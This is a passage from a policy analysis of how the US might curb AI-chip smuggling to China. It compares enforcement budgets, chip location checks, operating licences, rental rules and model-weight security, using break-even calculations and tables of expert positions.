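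Foster has an interest in the bill's success, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. But other evidence suggests that the basic method is feasible. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia's own Fleet Intelligence software could indicate which country a chip is in. The bill also requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law. Still, a demonstration doesn't show that the method would work on millions of chips whose owners are trying to defeat it, so the association has a better case for testing than for doing nothing.

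In a letter to the committee, the association and TechNet, another industry group, called for a review of feasibility and standards before any legislation, which roughly amounts to testing first. CSET's plan would do the testing after the law passes. Under it, BIS would at first let each company choose its own method, then decide which to require after seeing the results. That order seems better, since companies have had little reason to test methods that nobody requires.

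Security is the more serious technical objection. Dalton argues that a location check would add a communication path to the trusted execution environment, the part of the chip that customers rely on to keep their data private. Attackers could also target the landmarks, flooding them with traffic to make thousands of compliant chips seem to disappear.

The landmark doesn't need direct access to the protected area. The data centre's ordinary software can pass in a random number and pass out a signature, which is close to how these chips already prove their identity. But new firmware can still contain new mistakes, which could be very damaging when millions of chips share it. Chip designers should at least let outside experts attack the firmware before release. An attack on the landmarks would be less harmful, because the chips would keep running and BIS would lose its leads only until the servers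 recovered.

Dalton reports that CSET compared three places to put the signing function. Software is the cheapest and least secure, while hardware is the most secure but can't help with chips already in use. CSET recommends firmware as the compromise.

Nvidia worries most about **customers' trust**, according to Transformer, because foreign buyers who distrust American chips might go elsewhere. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* suggests that chipmakers in Europe and Israel could benefit by presenting themselves as free of US monitoring. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, said in Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that a tracking requirement could backfire if it is meant to preserve American leadership in AI.

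That is a reasonable long-term concern, but buyers have few alternatives now. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* attributes more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity to Nvidia and much of the rest to Google and Amazon, which are also American. Huawei can't meet existing demand for its chips.

Location checks might make American chips easier to buy. IAPS argued in 2024 that they could reduce the need for countrywide bans and licence requirements, and Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era of "trusted trade"* makes a similar case. Under the November rule, a Malaysian bank needs a licence for its chips even if it has no Chinese customers. Many such buyers would probably accept location checks if BIS approved them faster in return, but they could fairly object if it added the checks and kept the licence requirement unchanged.

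### How quickly new chips would cover the stock

A mechanism that exists only in new chips takes time to matter. If total computing capacity grows by a factor g each year, and every new chip has the mechanism, the share covered after t years is

share = 1 − 1/gᵗ

Epoch AI estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The table also shows a slower rate of 2.3.

| Annual growth | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
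|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 70% | 91% | 97% |
| 2.3 times | 57% | 81% | 92% |

Retirements would raise these shares slightly, because the oldest chips are usually retired first. But Epoch AI's growth rate covers the whole world, including chips that never leave the United States. The stock abroad may grow more slowly, which would lower the shares. The shares are also of computing power, and the share of individual chips would be lower because new chips are faster than older ones.

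The years are counted from the day the requirement takes effect, and that delay matters because the stock is growing so fast. Capacity grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, or 1.8 in 180 days. If Commerce used all the time available, moving the first deadline from 180 days to a year would therefore leave about 1.8 times as much computing power without a mechanism.

A high coverage percentage can also be misleading. If the requirement began a year from now, 91% of capacity would be covered two years later, but the uncovered 9% would be more than three times today's total capacity. Smugglers could concentrate on those older chips, which would be less attractive than new ones, though perhaps not by much while supply is short. Even servers built on Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, have tripled in price in China.

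A firmware update could reach many of the older chips at once, if they have a trusted execution environment. Owners would have to install it, and people running smuggled chips presumably won't. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The update would still help by clearing the honest owners, leaving BIS fewer chips to find. Nvidia could encourage installation by making it a condition of technical support.

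The bill covers chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, so its wording may not require a mechanism on a chip already in a foreign data centre until that chip changes hands.

### Chips that refuse to run

Newsroom America reports that Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips. The law could rely on paperwork, or the chip itself could enforce the licence. An authority would sign a permission for one chip, valid for a set period, such as 90 days, or a fixed amount of computing. The chip would check the signature, track how much time or computing was left, and slow or stop when the permission ran out. The owner might have to pass a location check to renew it.

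A licensing system would remove the biggest weakness of pinging alone, because disconnecting a smuggled chip would eventually make it useless. BIS wouldn't need to find the chip or persuade another government to seize it. But a fault in the system could also stop lawful data centres. A lawfully bought B300 chip costs its owner roughly $2 an hour, so a one-day outage affecting a million chips would waste about $48 million in hardware time alone. An attacker who stole the authority's signing key could do far more damage, or issue permissions to every smuggled chip in China.

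Operating licences would also give foreign buyers more reason for distrust than location checks, because Washington could turn off a Malaysian hospital's chips rather than only see where they are.

The most ambitious mechanisms would limit what a chip does. They might block a chip from joining a cluster above a certain size, or keep a signed record of how much computing went into a training run. The owner has physical access to the chip and may have months to tamper with it, so the designer would have to protect the processor, its memory and its connections against drilling, probing and replacement parts. A package that erased its keys when someone opened it would help, but it would make repairs harder and might destroy an expensive chip by accident.

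Published timetables for such mechanisms have become longer. The May 2025 bill would have allowed about three years for enhanced mechanisms, including the assessment and two years to act on it. The March 2026 version allows four years, and Commerce may decide not to require any. These deadlines are not engineering forecasts, but they are plausible for hardware because a new chip design usually takes two to three years to reach customers. Avellar's 2026 list of methods that could be ready in about a year contains only ways to detect violations.

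Nobody has publicly shown that an AI chip at commercial scale can resist tampering by a well-funded owner. It is also unclear how reliably a chip could detect a forbidden job, because training a model and running one use much of the same arithmetic, and a developer could divide a large job among clusters that each looked small.

Engineers have doubts about the simpler idea of a device that stops working in the wrong place. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes one interviewee who expected "huge costs" and thought people could easily defeat it. Some of the drawbacks, such as shorter battery life, don't apply to a data centre, but the risk of tampering does. A chip that shuts itself down gives its owner a strong reason to break the mechanism, whereas the owner of a chip that only reports its location can disconnect it from the network.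 Before requiring operating licences or use limits, the government should pay outside laboratories to attack prototypes, with budgets similar to a smuggling ring's.

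## Comparing the options when budgets, delays and uncertainty differ

Chips that can't run without permission might eventually stop more smuggling than any number of inspectors, but they don't exist yet, while BIS can send an inspector to Malaysia next month. An official needs the same few facts about each option to compare them.

| Option | Cost and who pays | First results | What it denies or delays | Where the adversary goes next | Evidence |
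|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More enforcement staff | $179 million a year from taxpayers | Overseas checks in 2027, big cases around 2030 | Smuggled chips | Other smugglers, rentals under false names | Fair on the scale of smuggling, poor on what an officer stops |
| Policing rentals | Some BIS staff; data centres and their lenders bear most of it | From 17 February 2027 | Large clusters abroad | Hidden ownership, smuggling, Chinese chips | Fair on the size of the route, a few weeks' worth on the rule's effect |
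| Location checks | A few million dollars a year for servers, plus unknown costs to chipmakers and customers | 2027 or 2028 | Diverted chips, if somebody follows up the leads | Disconnected or older chips | Good that they beat mass inspection, poor on deterrence |
| Weight security | No public estimate for SL4; laboratories pay | Months for repairs, years for isolated networks | Theft of whole models | Distillation, stolen methods, a weaker laboratory | Mostly expert judgement |
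| Whistleblower rewards | A share of fines, so mostly offenders | After Congress acts | Large smuggling schemes | Smaller and more secretive schemes | An analogy with securities fraud |

The evidence is so uneven that an exact ranking would be mostly guesswork. A break-even calculation needs less information. It shows what an option must achieve to justify its cost, and an official can then judge whether that result is likely.

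### What the BIS money would have to achieve

BIS wants $215 million more for fiscal year 2027, enough to buy about 7,200 chips at $30,000 each. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 280,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2025, so the extra money would break even if it prevented 2.6% of that flow. The break-even point is 6.5% at the low end of Epoch AI's range (110,000 chips) and 1% at the high end (751,000). ChinaTalk's estimate of 216,000 for the same year gives 3.3%, and the CNAS median of 140,000 for 2024 gives 5.1%.

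Some of the request has nothing to do with smuggling. Kessler told Congress that $20 million of it would go to the programme that investigates imports for possible tariffs. Counting only the $179 million for the enforcement unit lowers the break-even point to 2.1%.

The simple figure leaves out displacement and delay, which both raise it. If B is the extra yearly budget, Q the number of chips smuggled a year, v the value of denying one chip, d the share of stopped chips that the adversary replaces by other means, and e the share of funded years in which the new staff have an effect, the reduction needed is

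s = B / (Q × v × (1 − d) × e)

| Assumptions, using Epoch AI's median | Reduction needed |
|---|---|
| $30,000 a chip, no replacement, no delay | 2.6% |
| The adversary replaces half the stopped chips | 5.1% |
| Half replaced, and an effect in only three of five funded years | 8.5% |
| The same, but each denied chip is worth $100,000 | 2.6% |

The last row shows how much depends on v. The $30,000 is roughly what a lawful buyer pays for a chip, not what the United States gains when a Chinese developer goes without it. Shenzhen sellers were asking more than $300,000 per chip for B300 servers in October. At that value the first row would fall to about 0.25%, but that price includes smugglers' profits and would drop if Beijing released the H200s held in Hong Kong. Neither price reflects the danger to anyone else, since a seller would charge the same whether the chip was used to recommend products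 or to help design a missile. Market price is therefore only a stand-in for strategic value, for which there is no credible dollar figure.

### Location checks by the same test

CSIS puts the cost of location checks at less than $1 million for the firmware update and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers. Transformer cites IAPS for the same number of servers at about $25,000 each, so both publications are probably repeating one estimate.

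At the top of the range, the first year would cost $13.5 million, the price of 450 chips. Those chips are 0.16% of Epoch AI's median flow, which is a sixteenth of the break-even figure for the BIS request.

But the estimate covers only the cheaper part of the work. If the system produced 1,000 alerts a year that each needed a visit, the visits would cost another $7.4 million at BIS's implied cost of $7,400 a check and take up about 15 officers' time. Someone would also have to keep the record of where each chip belongs and test the firmware for security flaws.

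The largest cost may be lost sales. If foreign buyers' distrust cost American chipmakers $1 billion a year in profit, location checks would have to stop 33,000 chips, or 12% of the flow, to make up for it. CSIS warns that customers might turn to other suppliers, while CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* predicts that verification would let American companies export more. The evidence is too thin to estimate the effect on sales, or even to tell whether it would be a cost or a benefit. No one knows how much smuggling the checks would deter, either.

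### Rented chips and stolen weights

A smuggled chip may work for years, while a customer who loses a rental loses only the use of the chip from then on, so a fair comparison counts chip-years (one chip in use for one year). Spread over four years, a $30,000 chip costs $7,500 a year. At that rate, the smallest H100 cluster above the new threshold, 758 chips, is worth about $5.7 million a year, enough to pay for 12 enforcement positions. A team of 12 would therefore cover its cost by ending one hidden rental of that size each year, if the customer took a year to replace it.

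The large open deals are worth far more. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, at 82,000 H100-equivalents, comes to about $615 million a year by the same arithmetic. But BIS has already written the November rule, which covers deals like that one. The work still to be funded is finding customers who hide, which is harder.

The value of model weights can't be expressed as a number of chips, because it depends on how good the model is. If a theft would do $10 billion of harm, as in the earlier example, spending $215 million on security would break even if it lowered the chance of theft by 2.15 percentage points. That looks easier than cutting smuggling by several per cent, but only because of the $10 billion figure, which is invented.

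### Budgets that can't be moved

A single ranking of all the options has no obvious user, because the money for them comes from different budgets. Congress funds BIS through an annual appropriation, laboratories pay for security themselves, and chipmakers would pay for much of the work on location checks. Even if everyone agreed that weight security deserved the next $215 million, Congress couldn't simply move BIS's money to Anthropic's security team. BIS needs to know how to divide its own money, and a laboratory needs to know what to repair next.

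BIS also can't count on getting the budget it requests. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reports that the administration wanted $303 million for fiscal year 2026. Congress provided $235 million, which covered about 39% of the requested increase. The committees have been more generous this year, but BIS should still plan for getting half the money and put case-tracking software, technical experts and overseas officers first.

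Some resources are shared, most obviously legislative time. Putting the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures into the defence bill saves floor time, but lawmakers spend less time on each one. Mark Dalton of R Street Institute complains that this is inhibiting debate on the Act.

Allied goodwill is another shared resource. BIS needs host governments' help to inspect foreign data centres, and since November it has been asking some of them for it while their companies wait for BIS licences. Offering faster licences in return for unannounced inspections would be sensible.

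BIS is also short of staff who write rules and decide licences, and more agents wouldn't relieve that shortage. It has fewer of these staff than in 2024, yet they now have to handle comments on the remote access rule, the licence applications it creates and, if the defence bill passes, a new rule on chip security.

### Staff first or tracking first

The direct argument over which measures should come first began in July 2025, with an interview reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement*. Gregory Dunlap, a former head of BIS's Los Angeles field office who had joined the law firm Akin two months earlier, thought chipmakers weren't ready to add location checks. He also thought the checks would produce many false positives, which would take up companies' time and BIS's. He expected more funding, end-use checks and better due diligence by companies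 to do more. He said most field offices had only 10 to 12 agents, and many agents were handling about 30 cases at once.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act draw the opposite conclusion from the same shortage. CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks would let BIS "focus its limited resources" on smuggling, and AI Frontiers makes a similar case.

Kessler's testimony that officials have more leads than they can handle partly supports both sides. Although an extra lead doesn't help an agent who has no time to read it, a better lead helps a lot because the agent can drop a worse one. Resolving the dispute therefore depends on whether signals from chips would be better than the leads BIS already has.

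There is a rough benchmark for this. About 5.6% of the end-use checks in the inspector general's Russia audit found signs of a violation. Most signals from location checks will be silent chips, some of them belonging to honest owners. If smugglers have diverted and disconnected 1% of tracked chips, as in the earlier example, the quality of the signal depends on how many of the others are silent too:

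| Honest chips that are silent | Share of silent chips that smugglers diverted |
|---|---|
| 2% | 34% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 17% | 5.6% |
| 30% | 3% |

At a false-alarm rate of 2%, supporters of tracking are clearly right. Above 17%, Dunlap would be right, because an officer who visited silent chips at random would do worse than one making ordinary checks. The higher rates are plausible. CSIS points out that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once and that some data centres have no outside connection, for security reasons. On-site audits would remove some of those false alarms, and looking for batches of servers that vanished together would remove others.

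Nvidia may already have useful data on this. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia's software covers about 100,000 processors, though the company has given no start date for making foreign cloud firms use it. BIS should ask Nvidia how often those processors stop reporting, and why, before it writes a rule.

Dunlap's doubts about readiness look weaker now that the bill allows a year instead of six months and developers have demonstrated the method. Pinging also did better than inspections in CSET's simulations as a way to check where chips are. But CSET didn't compare it with an agent who builds a case from bank records, shipping papers and an informant, which is closer to what Dunlap had in mind.

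The order also matters less than the argument suggests, because BIS can start both. In an invented example, new agents take one year to become useful and find 200 extra diverted shipments a year. Location checks take two years to set up and help existing staff find 100. Together they bring the total to 600, because the checks produce better leads and there are more agents to follow them up.

| Plan | Extra shipments found in five years |
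|---|---|
| Start on location checks, hire agents once the checks work | 1,300 |
| Hire agents, start on location checks once they are useful | 1,600 |
| Start both now | 2,000 |

Funding agents first is better here than mandating tracking first, because agents can be in place sooner. Starting both at once is better than doing either first, and it is feasible because Congress is handling the funding and the tracking mandate in separate bills. But it depends on BIS having enough staff to write the tracking rules.

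### Starting slow options early

The same logic applies more strongly to options that take several years. Waiting until the government is sure it wants tamper-resistant chips would add the whole design period to the delay. If there is a 25% chance that it will want them by 2030, and each year without them would then cost $200 million, having them two years sooner is worth $100 million on average. Prototypes and attack tests that cost $20 million would be worth buying even though the government would probably never use the result. Designing isolated networks for model weights is a similar case.

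A slow option can also arrive too late to matter. Rehman objects that some of the Chip Security Act's deadlines fall later than Rehman expects advanced AI to arrive. Someone who expects the decisive models by 2028 should prefer an imperfect audit next year to a mechanism that becomes mandatory in December 2030, which would be worth almost nothing by then. Someone who expects a contest lasting decades should prefer the mechanism.

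### Other published priorities

In 2025, CSIS put BIS's staffing and analytical tools first. It then called for a feasibility review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology before any mandate, voluntary verification for trusted buyers, rules for cloud computing, and investment in talent and innovation. CSIS used weakest-link reasoning to support cloud rules, observing that an adversary able to rent chips no longer needs to import them. The November rule has since dealt with part of the cloud problem, so cloud rules should now rank lower.

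IAPS recommended a package of whistleblower rewards, notification requirements and location verification, along with the full BIS budget proposed at the time. A package seems better than adopting the measures in a strict order because each supplies something another needs. Avellar proposes a sequence only within verification, starting with cheap pings and moving to video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

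Kessler's top priority is more staff, and he says the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* lists 57 of the new positions as staff for enforcement leads and prosecution. These positions would be among the most valuable in the request if tips or location signals multiplied.

rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* tackles a narrower gap, an allowance of up to 1,700 chips. It would reserve part of the allowance for chips with a new security certification, so that buyers who wanted more chips would have a reason to accept tracking. Mechanisms could then spread without a general mandate, though a smuggler could still take the smaller allowance for ordinary chips.

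Several critics doubt that adding another control would solve the problem. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and its location wouldn't show which. That is a good reason not to rely on tracking to catch hidden renters, but a poor reason to ignore it against smugglers. Dalton makes a displacement argument, seeing the Chip Security Act as a response to the unintended consequences of earlier controls.

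| Position | Puts first | Reasoning | What would change the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunlap | Funding and end-use checks | Cost imposition | Proof that few honest chips go silent |
| CAIS Action Fund | Location checks | Cost imposition, through better-aimed staff | Many false alarms, or no staff to follow up |
| Dorsey | Location checks | Cost imposition: evasion becomes dearer and riskier | Cheap ways to fake a chip's reply |
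| Kessler | More agents | Cost imposition | Proof that poor case tracking causes most of the delay |
| CSIS | BIS capacity | Cost imposition, but weakest-link for the cloud | A successful large trial of location checks |
| IAPS | A package | Cost imposition | One measure supplying nearly all the good leads |
| Representative Lawler | Remote access | Weakest-link | Proof that few large renters remain |
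| Chatham House | Several layers | Cost imposition | One cheap route that can supply everything |
| R Street Institute | Caution about new controls | Closest to weakest-link, because of displacement | Proof that most lost computing stays lost |

Most of these positions rest on cost imposition, partly because nearly all of them concern smuggling, where nobody expects to stop every chip. Politicians use the phrase "weakest link", but the weakest-link argument appears mainly in the case for cloud rules.

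### Faster progress at home

The United States could also put the effort into its own AI instead of slowing China's. CSIS includes talent and innovation on its list because it thinks controls alone can't secure a lasting lead. Here the United States accepts that China will advance and tries to advance faster, so this is neither weakest-link reasoning nor, strictly, cost imposition.

For computing power, the comparison favours denying chips to China over adding them in the United States. CAIS Action Fund puts the American share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity at 75% and China's at 15%. If the goal is a high ratio of American to Chinese computing, keeping one chip from China does about as much as adding five in the United States. Spending $215 million on 7,200 chips for American researchers would therefore match stopping about 1,430 smuggled chips, or 0.5% of the chips smuggled in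 a year. The shares count computing by country, so they leave out what Chinese companies rent abroad. Including it would make the advantage of denial somewhat smaller.

That calculation doesn't apply to people or ideas. A visa for a leading researcher or a quicker permit for a power line costs the government little and might do more than thousands of chips. Neither would take up BIS agents' time, so the government has little reason to choose between them and enforcement unless they compete for time in Congress. Faster progress also gives rivals more to steal or distil, which makes weight security more valuable. The case for prioritizing domestic progress would be much stronger if controls turned out to speed up Huawei more than they slowed Chinese AI developers.

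### When nobody knows which route leaks most

The high end of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is about seven times the low end, largely because the detection rate is unknown. The public evidence for the remote access rule is similarly thin. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence of diversion and didn't establish how much of the problem needed new licences rather than better enforcement of existing rules.

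With uncertainty like this, spreading the money usually works better than guessing which route to fund. In another invented example, a defender has $100 million and two routes to police. Spending it all on the leakier route would deny the adversary 10,000 chips, and spending it all on the other would deny 2,000, but the defender has no idea which route is leakier. Returns diminish, and doubling the effect on either route takes four times the money. A $5 million study would have an 80% chance of identifying the leakier route.

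| Plan | Chips denied, on average |
|---|---|
| Guess, and spend everything on one route | 6,000 |
| Split the money evenly | 8,500 |
| Buy the study, and spend the rest on the route it favours | 8,200 |
| Buy the study, and spend about five-sixths of the rest on that route | 8,900 |

The study is worth its cost only if the defender doesn't trust it completely. The example also assumes that chips stopped on one route don't arrive by the other instead. If they did, the defender would have to police both routes anyway, because spending on only one would achieve little.

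Good measurement can be very cheap. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* used little more than the two countries' customs figures. BIS could learn more from a random sample. Most of its checks presumably go to suspicious buyers, so the results don't show how common diversion is among everyone else. If BIS picked 300 chips at random from its export records and its officers found all of them in place, it could be about 95% confident that smugglers had diverted less than 1% of the chips on record. At BIS's usual rate, 300 visits would cost about $2.2 million, or 1% of the budget increase it wants.

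A result like that would also help settle the argument about tracking. If diversion were as low as 0.1%, and 2% of the chips that had not been diverted were silent, fewer than one in 20 silent chips would be smuggled, and Dunlap's agents would do better working from their paperwork. If diversion were 3%, more than half the silent chips would be smuggled, and BIS would want the landmark servers as soon as it could get them.
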